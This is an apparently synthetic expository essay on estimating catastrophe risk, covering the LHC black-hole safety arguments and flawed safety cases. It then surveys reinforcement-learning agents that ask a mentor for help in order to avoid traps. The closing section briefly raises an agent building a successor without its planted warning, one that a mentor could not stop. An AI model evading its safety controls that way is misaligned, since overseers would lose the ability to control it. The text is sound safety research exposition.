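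Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the Earth throughout its history without destroying it. If they are protons, about 10²² of them have caused collisions more energetic than the LHC's. The LHC at full intensity would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC lifetimes. If the cosmic rays are iron nuclei, which spread their energy over 56 particles, the figure is still about 1,800.

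This argument has a gap. The LHC's protons collide head-on, so a black hole made there could be moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. Unless the Earth also caught the black holes made by cosmic rays, its survival doesn't show that the LHC's would be harmless. The forager would have the same problem if the birds she watched swallowed the mushrooms whole and passed them undigested.

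Giddings and Mangano calculate that either the Earth or the Sun would stop an electrically charged black hole, because its charge would drag on the matter around it. A black hole without charge would interact only through its gravity and would pass through both. They know of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge without evaporating, but they allow for the possibility and look for objects dense enough to stop an uncharged one.

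| Object | Rough distance needed to slow an uncharged black hole | Radius of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 3 million km | 6,400 km |
| White dwarf | 1.5 km | about 5,500 km |
| Neutron star | less than 0.1 mm | about 10 km |

A white dwarf is the remnant of a burnt-out star, with the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. Cosmic rays would make thousands of black holes in such a star every million years, even if all the rays were iron nuclei. A trapped black hole would grow roughly 19,000 times faster there than inside the Earth. Strong magnetic fields would drain the cosmic rays' energy before they reached the surface, so only stars with weak fields can serve as evidence. Astronomers know of several such stars that are heavy enough and more than a billion years old.

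White dwarfs rule out only some kinds of stable black hole, but the others would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. The theories differ in the distance below which gravity becomes stronger than Newton's law predicts. If that distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed the old white dwarfs. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. Both arguments apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometres. Neutron stars supply further evidence, although their magnetic fields are so strong that Giddings and Mangano had to consider black holes made in a companion star and fired into the neutron star.

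Natural events are evidence about a planned experiment only if they match it, so a more powerful collider needs a new check. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the check for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and ruled out the production of stable charged black holes.

### Nobody remembers being destroyed

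The Earth's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, even apart from the gap about fast black holes. Suppose 1,000 foragers each eat 20 mushrooms, and only the survivors can write letters saying they feel fine. If one mushroom in ten kills, about 120 letters will still arrive. Someone who reads one of them without knowing how many foragers set out can't tell whether the mushrooms are safe.

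Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that every observer lives on a planet that has survived so far. Even if some cosmic process sterilised the average neighbourhood every 10,000 years, a few planets would survive by chance for billions of years, and anyone living on one would find no such catastrophe in its past. The absence of one in our past therefore doesn't rule out such a process.

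They get around the problem by looking at things whose destruction we would have survived to notice. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or turned into a lump of exotic matter in the last 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have also seen intact planets around other stars, and many stars more than 10 billion years old. The white dwarfs are also good evidence, since we would still be here if they were missing.

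One hypothetical disaster can't be studied by observing other planets. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough event might tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread in a bubble at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Light from another planet's destruction would reach us at the same time as the bubble, so we could never see it happen.

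For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles strike a region of space once every τ years on average, the probability that the region is still intact at time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 55 times as likely to be intact after 5.1 billion years as after 9.1 billion, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom combine this with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date, and conclude with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a region less than once every 1.1 billion years on average.

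They then use this to set an upper limit on the risk from colliders. A safety review for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, had suggested that nature triggers dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do. Dividing the limit for natural collisions by 1,000 gives a risk from colliders of at most one in a trillion a year.

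The physicist Adrian Kent criticized both steps in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. He points out that some disasters, such as asteroid impacts, threaten planets only after they form. If the rate is the same for all planets, early and late ones are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so the risk can't be inferred from the Earth's late formation date. This objection doesn't apply to the bubbles, which would wipe out a region before its planets formed. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date only to argue against the risk from bubbles, and they thank Kent, among others, for finding loopholes in an earlier draft.

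Kent's objection to the figure of one in a trillion is harder to answer. He notes that under sufficiently cautious assumptions the RHIC review supports dividing by only 10, which would give one in 10 billion. The review considered those assumptions unlikely, but nobody had shown that the chance they were true was small compared with one in a trillion.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Kent's complaint applies to any very small estimate of risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it in general form. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that matters for the decision is

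P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in 1,000 of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, she thinks a catastrophe unlikely, and again says one chance in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

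Allowing for a flaw in the report can reverse a decision. If the mushrooms' spores put other people at risk and the forager's break-even probability is one in ten million, she would eat if she took the report at face value but refuse if she allowed for a flaw. The correction makes no practical difference when she risks only her own bread.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, P(X | not A), is roughly what the reader would have assigned without seeing the argument. An argument with one chance in 1,000 of being flawed can lower that probability by a factor of at most about 1,000, however small its own estimate is. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. The chance that the physics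 behind such an estimate is mistaken must be far larger than the estimate itself.

To gauge how common serious flaws are, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten papers in every 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That estimate comes from biomedical papers, and physics may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are also more likely to contain errors. An analysis for RHIC took about 30 steps to show that the risk from one kind of exotic matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the probability of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk being estimated. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for survival bias.

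Ord and colleagues separate three places where an argument can fail.

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat.
- The theory may be right but the model too simple. The designers of Castle Bravo expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.
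- The arithmetic may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Deliberately exaggerating the danger in their calculations, as the physicists did with nitrogen, protects researchers against wrong values for things their model includes. It would not have helped the designers of Castle Bravo, because they had left out the crucial reaction.

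A better protection is to have several independent arguments. Giddings and Mangano argue that black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would keep their charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and that the existence of old stars rules out the dangerous ones that remain. If each argument had a one in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But the first two draw on the same quantum principles, and the same two physicists assembled all three, so the true chance is probably higher.

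Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled the matter. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept a collider risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no justification for a figure that low without further argument. Someone who already thought stable black holes very improbable on general grounds might accept it, but their conclusion would then depend largely on that judgement.

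Ord and colleagues argue that their method doesn't forbid ordinary acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel, like the forager's two unsupported warnings. They also admit that their own paper may be mistaken. Even a reader who is 90% sure the paper is wrong should raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million, because a 10% chance that the true risk is one in a million already adds that much.

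They recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that researchers look for separate theories and models that lead to the same estimate, and that a "red team" try to prove the danger real. For the forager, this means asking a second botanist. At p = 0.3, one botanist who is right nine times in ten is worth 0.048 to her. If a second, equally reliable botanist examines the mushrooms independently, and she eats them only when both say they are safe, the pair is worth 0.055. If the second only repeats what the first told him, the pair is still worth only 0.048.

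## Can advice from a mentor replace dangerous trials?

A botanist can tell the forager what he knows about the mushrooms. An elderly neighbour may know as much without being able to explain it. She is eighty, and she eats some of the valley's mushrooms and avoids others. If she agrees to choose which mushrooms the forager eats, each choice is evidence about which ones beside the path are safe.

Suppose the neighbour would choose those mushrooms one morning in five if they were safe, and never if they were deadly. A forager who thinks they are deadly with probability p = 0.3 can let the neighbour choose her food every day until the neighbour picks them. If they are safe, the forager eats bread for four days on average before that happens, and can then eat the mushrooms daily. At γ = 0.99, this plan is worth about 0.067 to the forager, almost as much as the 0.07 she would get from the botanist's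 immediate report. She takes no risk, because she eats only bread or something the neighbour knows to be safe. If the neighbour chooses bread ten mornings in a row, the probability that the mushrooms are deadly rises from 0.3 to 0.80.

A learner on her own can't be guaranteed low regret in a world with traps. Since 2019, researchers have proved several guarantees for learners who can ask a mentor. These guarantees differ in what they require of the mentor, when the learner asks, and whose performance she can expect to match.

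### A mentor who never enters a trap

Kosoy calls her method delegative reinforcement learning. At each step the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor chooses an action, and the agent sees both the choice and the result. The action has the same effect as if the agent had chosen it.

The mentor must meet two conditions in every state. She must never take an action that destroys long-run value, which means she never enters a trap. Her probability of taking an action that is best in the long run must also be above some fixed number ε. Where every action is safe, even someone who acts at random may meet the second condition.

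The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's habits. It then repeats these steps.

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, as in Thompson sampling, and aim for a fixed number of steps to do what would be best if it were true.

2. Before each action, check every hypothesis still on the list. If all of them give the mentor some chance of taking that action, take it. Since the mentor never enters traps, the action is safe whichever of them is true.

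3. If any hypothesis gives the mentor no chance of taking the action, delegate.

4. Update the probabilities, and strike off any hypothesis that has fallen below a chosen threshold.

When the forager draws "deadly", she eats bread, which the neighbour might do under either hypothesis. When she draws "safe", she wants a mushroom, but the neighbour would never eat one if mushrooms were deadly, so the forager lets the neighbour choose. If the neighbour picks mushrooms, the forager rules out "deadly". If the neighbour picks bread on 17 of these delegated mornings, the probability of "safe" falls below the forager's 5% threshold, so she discards that hypothesis and stops asking.

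Ruling out hypotheses lets the agent become independent of its mentor, but it may rule out a true one. If the mushrooms are safe, there is a 2% chance that the neighbour will happen to choose bread on all 17 mornings, and the forager will then give up a good food. In other problems, the agent might wrongly rule out the hypothesis that predicts a trap.

Kosoy proves that the agent's normalised regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and that the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the planning horizon rises from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on regret falls tenfold and the number of delegations rises roughly tenfold. Regret is measured against the best policy for the true environment, so a patient agent can do much better than a mentor who only sometimes acts well.

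However, the constant can be large. It grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so having 100 times as many hypotheses makes the bound at least 1,000 times weaker. The proof also requires finite numbers of states and actions, and the agent's settings must suit a discount factor chosen in advance.

### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything, designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Like Inq, it is meant for every computable environment. At each step, it either maximises expected reward under its own beliefs or lets the mentor act.

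Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor's policy if the mentor took over for one step, two steps, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to ask. Its probability of asking cannot stay above any fixed positive level forever, because it would then gain an infinite amount of information, and its priors leave only a finite amount to gain.

Two guarantees follow, each with probability 1, provided that the agent's horizon does not keep growing. Mentee's probability of asking goes to zero, and so does any amount by which the mentor's policy is worth more than Mentee's. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor because it eventually predicts accurately what would happen under either policy, and would switch if the mentor's were better.

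The second guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, holds trivially for an agent already in a trap, because it compares the two policies only from that point on.

Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only its exploration is safe. One reason is that its prior treats the mentor's habits and the environment as independent. Mentee learns from what happens after the mentor acts, but it doesn't treat the mentor's refusal to do something as evidence of danger. A forager who reasoned this way at p = 0.1 could eat a deadly mushroom even after watching her neighbour avoid mushrooms like it for years. Kosoy's agent would take the neighbour's refusals into account, because each of its hypotheses links the environment to the mentor's behaviour.

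Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a simulated grid of 100 squares. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which all explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help on 6.7% of steps (±2.5 percentage points). The other three agents had no mentor, so the experiment mainly measures how useful it is to have someone who knows where the traps are. Testing Mentee's rule for when to ask would have required giving the other agents the same mentor.

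### Why the total risk must vanish

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set reward aside and consider only survival. In each of T rounds, the agent faces a new case and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs together gives the probability of getting through all T rounds. The agent's regret is

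(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

Most learning theory requires only that average regret per round go to zero, which is too weak when mistakes can be fatal. Suppose a forager makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 meals and 1,000 in a million meals, and each mistake carries a 1% risk of death. Her average added risk per meal falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, but her chance of surviving all the meals falls from 37% to 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

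The agent never sees its payoffs. For example, someone who survives a meal doesn't learn how likely it was to kill her. The agent therefore has to learn from the mentor's choices alone.

To apply those choices to new cases, it needs an assumption called local generalization. Let x be the present case, x′ an earlier one, and μ(x, a) the probability of avoiding catastrophe by doing a in case x. If m(x) is what the mentor would do in case x, the assumption is that for some constant L,

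|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Suppose L is 0.01 per centimetre of cap width, and the forager has seen her neighbour eat a mushroom 5 centimetres wide. If she eats one 6 centimetres wide, her chance of survival is at most one percentage point lower than if she did what the neighbour would do with that mushroom.

The agent doesn't have to know L, but it needs a measure of distance that puts dangerous cases far from safe ones. Cap width would be a bad measure if a deadly mushroom looked just like an edible one. The sudden crack in the ice posed a similar problem.

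### Too few questions

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions an algorithm asks grows more slowly than T, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as T grows. A regret of 1 means that the mentor would certainly have survived and the agent certainly will not. The result holds even if the agent knows L and all the cases in advance.

The proof relies on many small mistakes spread over cases that the agent never asks about. Each case is a number between 0 and 1, a range split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of the two possible actions is perfectly safe. With L = 1, the other action's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to one in 20,000 at its centre. Asking about one section reveals nothing about any other.

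Suppose the agent faces a million cases and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections, and it will be wrong in about half of them. That makes about 450,000 mistakes, with an average risk of one in 40,000 each. The agent's chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000.

The number of sections has to lie well between the number of questions and the number of cases. With a million sections, the agent would make about as many mistakes, but each would be so slight that the agent would have an 88% chance of surviving.

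### When the mentor's habits can be learned

The coin tosses make the mentor's policy impossible to predict, but real mentors usually follow some pattern. For example, the neighbour might eat every mushroom narrower than a certain width and leave the rest. After a few questions, the forager would know roughly where the cut-off is.

Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can avoid catastrophe if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in a setting without danger. They give two versions of this condition.

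- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. For cut-offs the number is one, because no cut-off would have the neighbour eat the wider of two mushrooms and leave the narrower. The cases must also be spread out enough that an opponent can't keep choosing ones right beside the unknown cut-off.
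- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This limits how many mistakes a good learner makes, even against an opponent who chooses every case, if someone tells her the right answer after each guess.

The algorithm has two parts. The first limits how many mistakes the agent makes. It keeps a weight on each candidate policy, asks the mentor what to do at random times, and reduces the weight of policies whose choices differ from hers. The second part limits how much risk each mistake carries. It compares the present case with earlier ones in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering, and asks her if none is similar enough.

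As T grows, the agent's total regret and the proportion of rounds in which it asks both go to zero. The rates depend heavily on n, the number of features needed to describe a case. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent asks in at most a T^(−1/(4n+2)) proportion of rounds. This bound falls to a tenth after a million rounds with one feature, but only after 10⁴² rounds with ten. An actual agent may need to ask much less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

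### From staying alive to living well

A forager who eats only bread can avoid poisoning, but she will do worse than a neighbour who eats safe mushrooms every day. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier results to reward. Its agent faces a decision process that may have infinitely many states, some of which the agent can never leave, and nobody resets it after a mistake.

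Regret here is the difference in total reward between a mentor and an agent who start from the same state and then act independently. A forager who dies on the first day therefore has enormous regret, because the mentor would have kept collecting rewards. Under the earlier assumptions about similarity and learnable policies, the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks the mentor both grow more slowly than T.

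To prove this, Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm with the earlier safety guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Because the agent never sees its payoffs, they don't affect its behaviour, and the guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The researchers can therefore choose payoffs that reflect where each action is likely to lead. The proof separates the reward an agent loses by reaching worse states from the reward it loses by choosing worse actions once there.

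The extension also improves the bound on questions. With ten features, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the proportion of rounds with a question falls to a tenth after 10²² rounds instead of 10⁴². The bound on average regret per round shrinks just as slowly.

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses and has to calculate a probability for each. The newer agent needs neither the list nor the probabilities, and it can handle states it has never seen before. But it is guaranteed only to match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible policy.

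### A warning planted on purpose

A dogmatic prior keeps an agent on one arbitrary policy by making it believe that deviating would be disastrous, so the agent never tests that belief. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) deliberately use a similar belief to keep an agent away from anything new. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. As good rewards accumulate, the agent becomes confident that its familiar surroundings will not produce a reward of −L, but it has no such evidence about anything unfamiliar.

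Suppose L = 1,000 and the forager gives probability q to the hypothesis that mushrooms lead to a reward of −1,000 forever. Bread is worth 0.5 and safe mushrooms 0.6, so she will refuse the mushrooms if q is above about 1 in 10,000. When the worst outcome was a reward of 0, she would refuse them only if q was above 1/6.

The agent usually maximises its expected reward, but it hands control to a mentor in two situations.

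- If the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. Since no reward exceeds 1, a probability q of receiving −L for ever limits the value of any plan to 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 1,000, a probability of 0.2% is enough to bring in a mentor.
- At random times, a mentor picked at random takes over for a while so that the agent can learn. At step t, this happens with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

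Ebtekar and Cohen prove one guarantee about performance and another about safety. The performance guarantee assumes that the true environment has positive weight in the prior and never gives a negative reward. It covers only mentors whose chance of selection is at least ε/log T, for any chosen ε > 0. It bounds the number of steps up to T at which the best of these mentors' policies would be worth at least ε more than the agent's from that point on. The expected number of such steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so for small ε, they make up a shrinking proportion of all steps that approaches zero.

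The need for mentors also falls toward zero, but slowly. At γ = 0.99, the random takeovers alone would still take up about 70% of the agent's time after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion.

The second guarantee concerns any event E that a computer program can recognise from the history so far, including the latest action. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. There is a constant C, the same for all events, such that if

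L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never triggers E until one of the mentors has done so. If E is a disaster and the mentors never cause it, then the agent never will either.

The guarantee works because the agent's prior gives substantial probability to simple hypotheses. If E is easy to describe, so is a world in which the first occurrence of E brings a reward of −L forever. A large enough L makes the risk unacceptable. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times as large.

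Mentors can overcome this warning by example. If a mentor triggers E and nothing terrible follows, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that the first occurrence is fatal. The second might still be fatal, so one example may not be enough. When L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent can't be responsible for any of the first 36 occurrences of E, so it won't copy a mentor's single slip.

No computer can run the ideal version of this agent, and an approximate version may fail to call a mentor when it should. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) calculates how accurate its predictions must be. If the error in its probabilities is at most b, its estimate of a plan's value can be off by as much as (L + 1)b. With L = 1,000 and b = 0.001, that is about 1, so a plan whose true expected value is −1.9 could appear to be worth more than −1, and the agent would carry on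 alone. This doesn't prove that a larger L is less safe, since changing L also changes the values themselves and perhaps the agent's choices.

### What the mentor has to supply

| Result | What it needs from the mentor | When the agent asks | What the agent can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | The mentor might never take the action it has in mind | The best policy |
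| Cohen and colleagues (Mentee) | A policy that the agent's prior includes | More often when it expects to learn more | The mentor, from the agent's current position |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | A learnable policy that carries over to similar cases | At random, and in unfamiliar cases | The mentor's chance of survival |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same | The same | The mentor's total reward from the start |
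| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never causes the disaster | At random, and when it expects a value of −1 or less | The best mentor, from the agent's current position |

Even a mentor who rarely makes mistakes may not be safe enough. Suppose the neighbour has a one in 100,000 chance of poisoning herself at each meal. She has a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 meals, but only a 0.005% chance of surviving a million. A forager whose chance of survival is close to her neighbour's is therefore almost certain to die within a million meals. Plaut and colleagues think that dangerous applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

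A mentor may also be safe only in situations she would have got into herself. The neighbour has never been poisoned partly because she never goes into the next valley. If the forager walks there alone and then asks what to eat, the neighbour may know no more than the forager does. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem for their own agent, whose mentors have to take over after other policies have acted. They also note that an agent might build a successor without the planted warning, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

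An agent that copies a cautious mentor may miss something better. If the mushrooms are safe but the neighbour avoids them because of an old taboo, a forager who copies her loses 0.1 a day for life, though her regret relative to the neighbour is still zero. Kosoy's second condition rules out this neighbour, but the forager can't check that condition without already knowing whether the mushrooms are safe. The planted warning has a similar drawback, because it treats good and bad novelties alike. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent may be unable to achieve a result that none of its mentors could achieve. They suggest that more adventurous mentors could help, if someone can first establish that those mentors are safe.

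A mentor who can recognise danger could instead let the agent act freely and block its dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee where it is possible, because it interferes less with a successful agent. But they expect that in complex environments a mentor will avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing they are dangerous. The neighbour may never have cooked a certain mushroom with wine simply because nobody in the village does. A forager who copies her is safe from that danger, but she wouldn't think to stop one from adding wine.

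Her knowledge must have come from somewhere, perhaps from parents who had seen people poisoned, or from animals that ate the mushrooms first. Cohen and colleagues compare a mentor to parents who try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not her neck. By the time the child leaves home, she should know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. What one generation learns through harm can protect many later learners. But a mentor's avoidance of an act, like an old taboo, is evidence of danger only if someone has tried the act or studied it in another way.
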